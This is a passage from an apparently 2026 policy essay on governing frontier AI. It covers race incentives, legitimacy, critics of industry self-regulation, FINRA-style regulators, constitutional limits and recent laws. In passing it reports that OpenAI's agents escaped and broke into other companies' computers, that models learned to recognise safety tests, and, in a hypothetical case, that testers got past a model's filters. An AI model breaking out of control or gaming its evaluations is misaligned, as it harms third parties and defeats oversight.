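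Given the result about information, transparency laws that make companies publish how capable their unreleased models are might speed up the race. But Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust, and companies can't keep an agreement to slow down if none of them can check the others.

### How far the model applies

These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes one race, one winner, and an exact trade-off between safety and speed. In practice, some safety work also improves the product, since customers don't want an agent that breaks into other companies' computers. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, share the gains and losses, and have little to gain by defecting.

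*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, modelled AI development as a race over many rounds. When the race can be won soon, teams that ignore safety tend to win, which harms society. When the race is long, society would sometimes be better off if teams took more risks, so a rule that always demanded caution would do harm. This is a good argument against treating every AI product as part of a dangerous race, but it is much less reassuring about companies that expect to build superintelligence within a few years.

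Amodei said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". When the company dropped its guarantee to hold back inadequately protected models, it said in a statement quoted by Thomas that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments on that scale needs revenue from new models, which makes a long pause very expensive.

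Competing companies sometimes copy each other's precautions. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same. This precaution probably spread easily because neither company had to slow down to adopt it.

A company can also make its restraint conditional. It might promise to delay a model for three months if its main competitors do the same, and to end the delay if one of them cheats. This protects it from being the only one to stop. Conditional restraint works best when the companies expect to deal with each other many times, because a company that cheats loses the others' future cooperation. Near the end of a race, that threat gets weaker. If a company expects that building the first self-improving system will put it permanently ahead, it has no reason to care whether the others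 will cooperate afterward.

Conditional commitments can also lower standards. Under the clause about competitors in OpenAI's 2025 framework, one company's recklessness could have led a careful company to weaken its own rules.

An agreement between competitors also has to comply with antitrust law. Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, is interested in having the Federal Trade Commission publish a "no-action letter" saying it won't treat a narrowly defined slowdown as a cartel, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He also warns that anticompetitive moves presented as safety measures would undermine the whole case for such an agreement. Even with a letter, a public official would still have to decide whether an agreement was a slowdown of the permitted kind or an anticompetitive one.

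### Who gave them the right

Suppose a family owns a dam above a town and maintains it perfectly. The family alone decides how high the water may rise, and the townspeople can neither inspect the dam nor object. They have a complaint even if the dam never fails, because their safety depends on the family's goodwill.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) follows the philosopher Philip Pettit in defining domination as an uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. To avoid it, the people affected by a decision must have a practical way to challenge, review and override it. Rost separately requires legitimacy, which means that those who govern justify their decisions with reasons that the people bound by them can understand and reasonably accept. Publishing a safety framework can help a company justify its decisions, but it doesn't give anyone outside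 the company a way to override them.

Amodei largely accepts the objection. He told Anderson Cooper that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". When Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one", as Fortune reported.

One reply is that companies often make decisions that affect strangers without a public vote, as carmakers do with each new model. But legislators set limits on cars, and people injured by a car can sue its maker. Buyers can also choose another car, while people who never use AI can't opt out of an AI catastrophe.

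Companies can involve the public voluntarily. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026 and gave people six weeks to comment. This is better than writing the code in private, and commenters might spot a mistake, but Microsoft still decides which comments to accept. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) want rules that include representatives of civil society and give a stronger voice to creators, users and others affected by AI.

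Putting a public body in charge doesn't automatically solve the problem. Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI, including voluntary commitments by frontier developers and a risk-scoring program called COMPAS used in American criminal courts. Judges apply the scores in public courts, but defendants can't inspect the algorithm, so he rated COMPAS "strained" on both legitimacy and protection from domination. He rated US regulation of medical devices "strong" on accountability, because companies have to report problems and the regulator can recall a product. The two cases differ in what people can inspect and contest. These are one researcher's ratings, as Rost acknowledges, and others might score the cases differently.

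A national law also excludes many of the people at risk. An American statute could give voters in Ohio some control over OpenAI, but none to people in Kenya, who would suffer from the same catastrophe. This weakens any single government's claim to settle the matter, but a company's claim is no stronger for it, since the company answers to even fewer people.

### Whether the warnings are a bid for power

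Some critics also distrust the companies' reasons for talking about superintelligence. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, 2025), O'Sullivan calls the prophecy "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He argues that executives who warn of a catastrophe only they understand make themselves look indispensable and draw attention away from harm AI already does, such as the constant surveillance of warehouse workers. Debate then moves from whether anyone should build such a system to which company will build it most responsibly.

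O'Sullivan wrote before the companies turned towards binding law in 2026, and later events weakened part of his argument. He thought that the role of humanity's guardian required "minimal regulation", but by November Amodei wanted the government to be able to block the training of Anthropic's own models. The break-ins also blurred his distinction between actual harm and hypothetical catastrophe, because the companies whose systems OpenAI's agents entered were real victims. His point about who decides holds up better, because lawmakers can pass a strict law and still assume that a few companies will build superintelligence.

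Unlike O'Sullivan, Karpf believes that these warnings are sincere and not just marketing. But he thinks the people giving them are wrong about superintelligence, because they belong to a close community that has talked itself into extreme conclusions. He fears that the companies will make everything worse as they rush towards an imaginary future, and writes that they have "neither the will nor the enforcement capacity" to limit the harm they do.

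Karpf is less accurate about what the companies want. He says they believe the industry should regulate itself, or at least that its leaders should write accords for governments to enforce. But OpenAI called on Congress to pass mandatory rules the day before his essay appeared. Karpf could fairly answer that OpenAI would still have a large part in drafting those rules.

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs until early 2025, now works for an investment firm. He also doubts the danger but wants outside rules. He called the idea of a Terminator-like robot killing everyone "just nonsense" (Lester, 2026, *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg*). A month earlier, he had told a conference that the labs could not keep marking their own homework for the next 10 or 20 years (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*).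 He was worried about a public backlash, which he saw in the many data centre projects cancelled across the United States, and about the concentration of power in a few people.

Other critics distrust the companies because they take the danger seriously. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". The 1,200 or more lab employees in Nolan's report who asked Washington for help with a slowdown evidently didn't think their employers could manage one alone.

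| Critic | View of superintelligence | What the critic wants |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Clegg | The warnings are exaggerated | Basic standards of transparency, testing and accountability for every company |
| Karpf | An imaginary future, pursued by sincere believers | Fewer data centres, and a shift of power within the industry after its financial bubble bursts |
| O’Sullivan | Speculation that hides present harm | Democratic control of AI, including citizens' assemblies with real authority |
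| Tom Wheeler and Bill Baer | A less immediate risk than concentrated power | An expert federal agency |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | A real risk of losing control | A named person for each major decision, and a supervisor who can stop a system |

People who disagree about whether superintelligence is coming can agree that companies shouldn't evaluate themselves and still want very different laws. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has little reason to support limits on training compute, and may see them as protection for the largest companies. Someone who expects it soon may consider Clegg's standards far too weak, since he said they need not include testing before release.

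Motive is also poor evidence of whether a danger exists. Tobacco companies had a financial reason to deny that smoking caused cancer, and AI companies may have one to exaggerate what their products can do, but judging either claim requires examining the evidence. Axios observed that the people lobbying hardest for regulation have the most money and the most to lose from a slowdown. This is consistent with both sincere fear and a plan to burden smaller competitors. A better test of sincerity is how much a proposal would hurt the company that makes it. Outsiders can learn little about a company's motives from its support for a rule that mostly restates its current practice. Asking for the government to have the power to stop its next training run would be stronger evidence of sincerity, because the company would risk serious harm to its own business.

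### What companies can do better

Companies know far more about their models than anyone else. Thomas points out that much of this knowledge is secret or exists only in their staff's experience, and that government rules on hiring and pay make it hard for governments to recruit people who could interpret it. Companies can also change a test within days of discovering that a model has learned to recognise it.

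Ball saw a danger in acting too early. Before he joined OpenAI, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that his big concern was locking in a bad arrangement and so creating the world people wanted to avoid. A broader defence in City Journal compared today's alarm about AI with alarm about the railways in 1881 and called self-regulation the path with "the best prospect for sensible measures".

Expertise and speed are good reasons to let companies help write the tests, but weaker reasons to let a company decide whether its own result is good enough, because that depends on how much risk other people should bear. An engineer who knows that a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster can't determine from that number alone whether the risk is acceptable. O'Sullivan similarly argues that citizens can debate predictive policing without understanding how engineers train a neural network.

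Critics of the White House accord mostly object to this second kind of decision. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, argues that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. Former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan called big technology companies' attempts at self-regulation "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) is less dismissive, but also concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

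Voluntary standards can still serve as drafts for law. In 2026, AI executives offered the G7 governments a shared system for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting it, adding governments and civil society to the process, and making the results binding. Rosenbacke and colleagues studied fifty older ways of holding people to account, from football referees to banking supervision, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Banks, for example, agreed to supervision among themselves before the law required it.

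That history is encouraging, but it probably leaves out many voluntary rules that never developed into anything, because people are much less likely to remember them. Frontier AI already has one success, California's law making the companies' voluntary safety frameworks a legal duty. Those frameworks also shaped what the law left out, which is why each large developer still decides how much risk its own framework will allow.

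## An industry regulator under government supervision

A supervised self-regulatory organization would take that decision away from individual developers without giving it entirely to civil servants. The industry would pay for the regulator and help write its rules, the law would require every frontier developer to follow them, and a government agency could overrule the regulator. In the summer of 2026, Google, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent all backed versions of this idea. Their main model was FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers.

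### Stockbrokers and the power grid

In 1934, Congress put stock exchanges in charge of regulating themselves under federal supervision. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), thought the government should keep a shotgun behind the door, "loaded, well oiled, cleaned", and hope never to use it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says little of that restraint survived. In 1975, Congress gave the SEC much more power to approve and change the industry's rules. Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy writes in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that Congress didn't generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory body until 1983.

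FINRA now has a budget of $1.3 billion, funded by industry fees and almost as large as the SEC's. Thomas, who proposed an AI equivalent in April 2026, explains that FINRA changes its rules on two tracks. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A full rewrite first needs public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months.

FINRA examines brokers and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a broker, order it to repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC can also enforce the law against brokers directly, even if FINRA has been lenient.

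The American power grid has a similar arrangement. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for power companies, such as how to keep trees away from transmission lines, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standards were voluntary until Congress made them binding after a 2003 blackout cut off power to about 50 million people. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular problem. But Thomas points out that FERC can't impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate, whereas the SEC can rewrite a FINRA rule itself.

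### Three proposals in one summer

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which would have independent and industry directors, pay market salaries and employ people with security clearances. Every company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, outside auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own safety framework, and the developer would vouch to the FARO that it had done so before releasing a materially new model. Audits against common technical standards would follow once those standards existed.

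Until then, Google's regulator would mostly confirm that companies were obeying rules they had written for themselves. Auditors would report to it confidentially, after giving the company a chance to respond and plan corrections. This secrecy would hide from the public which companies kept failing, although it makes sense for security flaws that nobody has fixed. The paper doesn't specify who could stop a release. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, called the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, although the paper's main examples are bodies with binding rules. The American Medical Association is wrongly included among those examples, since doctors don't have to join it and state boards license them.

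Google's choice of risks matters even more for superintelligence. Its eventual capability test would measure whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google doesn't mention testing whether a model could escape its developer's control or build its own successor. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem as well as recommending rules for it.

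Hassabis published his own plan on July 14 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His Frontier AI Standards Body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. They would replace outdated tests, perhaps every three months to begin with, and eventually write secret ones that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

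Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis sets no deadline for this and doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough, so a company that disliked them could argue for years that they weren't ready. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio saw the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted a precise plan for making the tests compulsory. Axios noted that Amodei's proposed agency, by contrast, could block a release from its first day.

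Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs "if deemed necessary". To do this, the body would need not only to test finished models but also to know what each company was training next and have some way to hold it back. It would also need a law, partly because of the antitrust problem.

Hassabis told Axios he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). For a few weeks this seemed possible. Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. The plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies annoyed by the improvised restrictions of June. Claims Journal (2026), which reprinted the story,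 noted that nobody had yet explained how the regulator would be funded, what it would test or exactly what the SEC would do.

The White House's draft executive order for such a regulator had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Stan reported that it had too little support inside the administration. Even with a signed order, the president could only have invited companies to join the regulator and favoured those that did. Requiring every frontier developer to join would take an act of Congress.

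### Thomas's design

The proposals left out most of the details that determine whether a regulator works. At the end of July, Thomas published a much fuller design.

| | Google | Hassabis | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | The federal government, with no agency named | A new agency built from part of CAISI |
| Who decides which models count | The FARO or the government's standards institute, after a start at 10^26 operations | The standards body | The supervisor, after a start at 10^26 operations |
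| Who checks | Outside auditors | The standards body, with federal agencies and laboratories | The industry body's own enforcement staff |
| Who can stop a model | Not stated | Nobody at first, later the standards body through a compulsory test | The industry body before deployment, the supervisor afterwards |
| Models used only inside the company | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Must pass the tests too |

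Membership would be compulsory for frontier developers. Thomas gives the supervising agency the power to define that group, because the definition determines who has to obey the rules and who gets to vote on them. If the members controlled the definition, they could include a small competitor to burden it with costs, or exclude it to deny it a vote.

Choosing the supervisor is harder. The SEC has by far the most experience with self-regulatory bodies, but it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone make a virus. The Energy Department isn't used to regulating, and a new independent agency could take years to set up. Thomas would move CAISI's model testing and interagency coordination out of the standards institute that houses them and build the supervisor around them inside the Commerce Department. But CAISI is unstable at the moment. Its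 director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, Kahn reports, and the administration had already replaced its original choice because he had once worked for Anthropic.

A board would approve the rules and decide disputes, while technical staff would draft the rules and enforcement staff would do the testing. In his April version, Thomas gave every member company a seat on the board. He now wants the members to elect a smaller number of industry governors, so that no single company is guaranteed a vote, and wants independent governors to outnumber them by two or three. A new governor would need a majority among the industry governors and another among the independents, and the supervisor could veto whoever was elected.

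The body would also need a reason to keep improving its rules, since its members would prefer to write one adequate set and stop. Thomas therefore combines the powers of the two existing supervisors. The agency could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, as in electricity, and impose its own if the industry's answer was poor, as in finance. For example, if the agency learned that models had started recognising a standard test, it could give the industry 60 days to propose a better one. The companies would then have to propose a credible test or accept one designed by officials.

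Enforcement staff would audit data selection, training and monitoring as well as finished models. Each developer would name safety officers, who might need a licence from the industry body to sign off on tests. An officer who refused to approve a dangerous model could lose their job but would keep the licence and could work elsewhere, whereas signing a false report could end their career. Officers from all the companies would sit on a joint committee that could report directly to the board.

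Thomas expects good engineers to cost about $1 million a year each. He would pay for them with a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and maximum rate. A staff of 300 engineers would cost $300 million a year, or 0.1% of $300 billion of spending on computing. The levy would spread the cost widely, and no company could punish the regulator by withholding its share. But it wouldn't separate the regulator from the industry as neatly as Thomas suggests, because Google both sells computing power and develops frontier models.

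### Foreign and downloadable models

Foreign developers would have to meet the American rules but would get no vote or board seat. Thomas thinks this is unavoidable because their staff couldn't get clearance for sensitive tests and Congress would never let a Chinese company examine an American model's hacking capabilities. If a foreign company keeps its model on its own servers, US cloud services and resellers could offer it only after the industry body certified the American version.

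Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are harder to regulate because their makers may have no reason to cooperate. Thomas would make the businesses that deploy them responsible instead. The supervisor would test such models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. A bank that wanted to use one would pick it from the register and declare, under penalty, that it hadn't weakened the safeguards or made the model more dangerous by further training.

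These rules would constrain most companies, but not a determined person with a downloaded copy and enough computing power. They would do even less to constrain a foreign government. Kahn points out that a country could build a powerful model for military use, never try to sell it in the United States, and still put people everywhere at risk. Google hopes that governments will eventually recognise each other's approvals, but that would help only with countries that agree to test.

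### From a failed test to federal court

Suppose a developer called Alder finishes a model that scores 62% on a biology test where the rules set a limit of 50%. Under Thomas's scheme, Alder would have to put the model through a longer set of tests before anyone, including its own researchers, could use it. Exceeding the limit wouldn't prove that the model was dangerous.

The model fails two of these. In one, testers get past its filters and obtain useful instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Alder's engineers reply that the testers had a laboratory and more expertise than any realistic attacker. The enforcement staff disagree, and the two sides try to settle. Alder might offer to strengthen the filters, restrict the model to vetted customers for three months and pay for a second round of tests. Thomas expects nearly all disputes to end in a settlement, because both sides usually want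 a safer model more than a punishment.

If they can't agree, Alder gets a formal hearing. If it loses, it can appeal to the industry body's board, then to the supervising agency, and then to a federal court. The model stays switched off until Alder wins or the model passes. If Alder releases it anyway, the agency can suspend it and impose a large fine, even if the industry body would rather do nothing.

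Thomas doesn't say how long this would take. If the hearing, the board and the agency each took two months, Alder would wait half a year before reaching a court. At Anthropic's estimated rate of progress, the newest models could by then complete tasks nearly three times as long as when the dispute began. Alder would therefore be under heavy pressure to settle, even if its engineers were right about the test. This is a drawback of the scheme, though the burden falls on the company rather than on the people the virus might kill.

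### Capture, and FINRA's own record

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, for example when staff expect to work for those firms later or hear the industry's view far more often than the public's.

FINRA's critics think this has happened to it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it. Kahn also quotes Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who said that some large firms found it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to follow the rules properly. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", it didn't use the label at all. SLCG Economic Consulting, which isn't neutral because it advises law firms on securities cases, found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the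 label.

An older scandal is more worrying for AI. In 1994 economists found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, who quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, were avoiding the odd eighths for many popular shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to regulate these dealers. The SEC responded by requiring the regulator to broaden its board and include seats for the public.

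Thomas expects AI companies to want their competitors scrutinised, because some company will always gain from strict enforcement of a particular rule. That is plausible when a rule hurts one company more than another, but competitors can also gain from the same practice, as the Nasdaq dealers all did from the wide gap. Frontier developers could share an interest in high limits, short tests or a definition of danger that leaves out self-improvement, and then none of them would have a reason to complain.

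The number of members also matters. FINRA has more than 3,000, so it does not depend on the goodwill of any one of them. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen, all rich and politically powerful, which Hoefer sees as a serious risk of capture. Thomas agrees that this risk requires strong independent governors and protection for whistleblowers, but he also argues that outsiders can watch a dozen companies much more closely than thousands. He is right if the results are public, but Google's confidential audits would remove much of that advantage.

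An independent majority on the board is a weaker defence than it sounds. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, so the industry governors need to persuade only two other governors to win a vote. Thomas's rule for appointments gives the companies an extra advantage, because a majority of the industry governors could reject every independent candidate they expected to be tough. Over several years, the independent seats could fill with people the industry was comfortable with.

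Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, warn of a similar "composition drift", in which public members' own interests gradually pull a board away from the public interest. Two of them have worked on AI in government, Nguyen at the National Security Agency and Tabassi at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by issuers and gave high ratings to bad mortgage investments before 2008. The comparison is only partly fair, because an issuer could take its business to another agency, whereas a frontier developer couldn't choose a different regulator or stop paying the levy.

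Their remedy is to divide the work. Neutral funders would pay for defining "safe" and "tested", the industry would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public would run the tests. Developers would also have to commit money and access to their models, including internal ones, together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. This would protect the definitions much better than counting board seats. The drawback is that the people who wrote the standards might know less about the newest models than the people they were regulating.

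Government agencies can also fail. Bernard Madoff ran his fraud for years as a member of FINRA and its predecessor, and the SEC missed it too, despite detailed warnings. Thomas notes that the SEC has reviewed the self-regulatory model several times and concluded that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the danger of capture. The SEC has an interest in that conclusion, because without FINRA it would have to do far more work itself. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, draws a more cautious lesson from finance and would give self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role beside public oversight.

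### What a private body may do

The US Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry's producers and miners set binding wages and hours for everyone else. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which producers only proposed prices and a federal commission decided them. Under this rule, called the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body can draft, advise and investigate if public officials make the final decisions.

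Courts still disagree about how much control the government must have over a private regulator. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a law that let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could approve or refuse the rules but not change them. Within weeks, Congress gave the commission the power to change them. Thomas includes a similar power in his design for this reason, although he worries that a political appointee could use it to take over writing the rules. He would limit edits to subjects listed in the law and let companies challenge the edits in court.

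Punishment raises the same problem. In 2024 another appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the case, because expulsion would destroy the business. FINRA changed its rules, and Hoefer reports that in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge. This matters for an AI regulator because refusing to let a company release its main product could be as damaging as expelling a broker. If the refusal counted as a punishment, the supervising agency might need to review it at once, before it took effect.

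The Cato Institute argues that if the government supervises loosely, a private body uses public power without answering to the public, but if it supervises tightly, companies face the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. The body could limit those delays by changing test questions overnight, as FINRA does with minor rules, and waiting for the agency's approval before blocking a model. Cato recommends a similar arrangement, with legal deadlines for the agency and temporary safeguards during an appeal.

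Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, thinks no amount of supervision would be enough. He is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which argues in a current case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*, that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires people with significant federal authority to be appointed by the president, usually with the Senate's approval, or in some cases by a court or the head of a department. FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal securities law, but they were not appointed this way.

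Supporters can answer that FINRA and its predecessor have worked like this for decades under an agency that can reverse their decisions, and that Alpine recently lost. Morgan could still win, and his argument would apply equally to an AI regulator. Congress could reduce the risk by leaving fines, suspensions and final decisions on releases to government officials. Hoefer calls this "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". He would also have the regulator's authority expire after five years unless Congress voted to renew it. The vote would expose a failing regulator, but companies would know when to lobby for its abolition, and the expiry date could easily fall during a dangerous period.

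### A board the president can't dismiss

For most of the twentieth century, Congress protected the heads of some agencies from political pressure by letting the president remove them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. *Trump v. Slaughter* arose because President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving such a reason. According to Thomas, the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will.

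He uses this to argue for a private board. An official who blocked a model made by one of the president's allies might be fired the next day. The governors of a private body would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them, so they could make an unpopular decision and keep their seats.

This protection has a large gap, because the supervising agency would still answer to the president. Under Thomas's design, the agency would approve every rule, the budget and the most important punishments, so a president who wanted weak regulation could have it reject strict rules or leave them pending. The board could object in public and perhaps go to court, but it couldn't put a rule into force alone. The board's independence would be most useful against sudden, improvised orders like those of June 2026, because the agency would have to overrule published test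 results and give its reasons.

The argument also makes the constitutional problem worse. Courts accept private regulators because public officials control them, while Thomas values this one partly because the president can't control its board. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the job protection given to members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nominally private organisation that regulates auditors, and treated them as officers of the government. Google lists that board as one of its models for an AI regulator. If judges saw an AI regulator's governors in the same way, the president would probably need the power to remove them, and Congress couldn't name the first governors in the law, which Thomas suggests it might do.

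### One body or several

Cato proposes replacing the single regulator with several private bodies. One for cyber risks would work under the government's cybersecurity agency, another for biology would work under the health department, and several evaluators might compete within one field. CAISI would define which models count as frontier and set a minimum standard for all of them. Only a government agency could punish a company or keep a model off the market.

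Specialists would probably write better tests in their own fields, and no single private organisation would have power over everything, but this plan fits superintelligence badly. No existing department is responsible for the danger that people lose control of a model, and Cato doesn't assign it to one. A single system could also combine risks, for example by breaking into a laboratory's computers to order the materials for a virus. The cyber body might find the hacking manageable and the biology body might find the model's knowledge manageable, without either testing the two together. Competition between evaluators would also bring back the credit-rating problem, because companies would look for the most lenient evaluator. Cato recognises that danger and relies on the minimum standard to contain it.

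Nguyen and colleagues warn of a different weakness in a single body. Its early access to every leading lab's unreleased models would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Unlike an examination of a stockbroker, a test of a model could also produce a national security secret, such as a new way to attack power stations. Nguyen and colleagues want a small group with security clearances to handle such findings, and rules set in advance about what the public, the company and the government each get to see. They also doubt that anyone can yet measure frontier models well enough to certify them. They would have the regulator certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single set of scores, and say openly that its early results are provisional.

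An ordinary government agency could have many of the same strengths. In a summary published in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier writes that existing government systems aren't suited to detecting these risks or judging the labs' safeguards. That supports building new expertise, but not necessarily in a private organisation. Thomas admits that Congress could in theory let an agency pay market salaries, collect fees from the industry and change its rules quickly. He doesn't believe it would, because it has never combined all of those features in a direct regulator.

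The federal government has come fairly close to matching a private regulator's flexibility on funding and pay. The office that supervises national banks is funded mostly by fees from those banks and pays more than the normal government scale, though nowhere near $1 million for an engineer. If the Constitution requires government officials to make every decision that seriously harms a company, the private body would be left with research, testing and drafting, and its main advantage would be higher salaries. That could still be worth having, because a regulator that can't hire people who understand the models won't know when to use its power to stop one.

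## Legal duties and licensed outside verifiers

Legislators can also bind frontier developers without creating an industry regulator. They can write duties into a statute, require outsiders to check compliance, and let officials and courts punish breaches. The European Union and three American states have passed laws on frontier models, though these still rely heavily on companies' own reports. The most detailed bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would license the outside checkers and let the government stop a dangerous model in an emergency.

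### The laws already made

The EU's AI Act carries the largest fines. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, and must report serious incidents without undue delay.

A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious security breach such as stolen weights within five, and a death within ten. They also send the Commission a safety framework and a report on each model, but they set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

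For the first year, the Commission could not fine the makers of these models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, examine a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's orders apply only to the European market, so a developer ordered to withdraw a model there could still train its successor elsewhere.

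California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must publish frameworks and model reports, and tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it thought labs could otherwise face growing incentives to cut back their own safety programmes. The act stops a company from quietly abandoning its framework, but it doesn't require an outside audit, so the company can keep a framework that is inadequate.

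New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the state had opened registration for developers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

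California has also considered how to choose outside assessors in SB 813, a bill that OpenAI endorsed in September. Under a 2025 version, developers could have sought certification voluntarily, and a certificate would have helped them defend against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. Developers with poor safeguards would have had much less reason to apply than those that expected to pass, which is a good argument for making verification compulsory.

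### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its break-ins. One of the Republicans, Erin Houchin, called the escape exactly the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

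Duties under the bill increase with the developer's revenue and AI spending. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model, covering its intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. It would also have to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Because the deadline depends on when the company learns of an incident, a developer that monitors its models poorly could take much longer to report.

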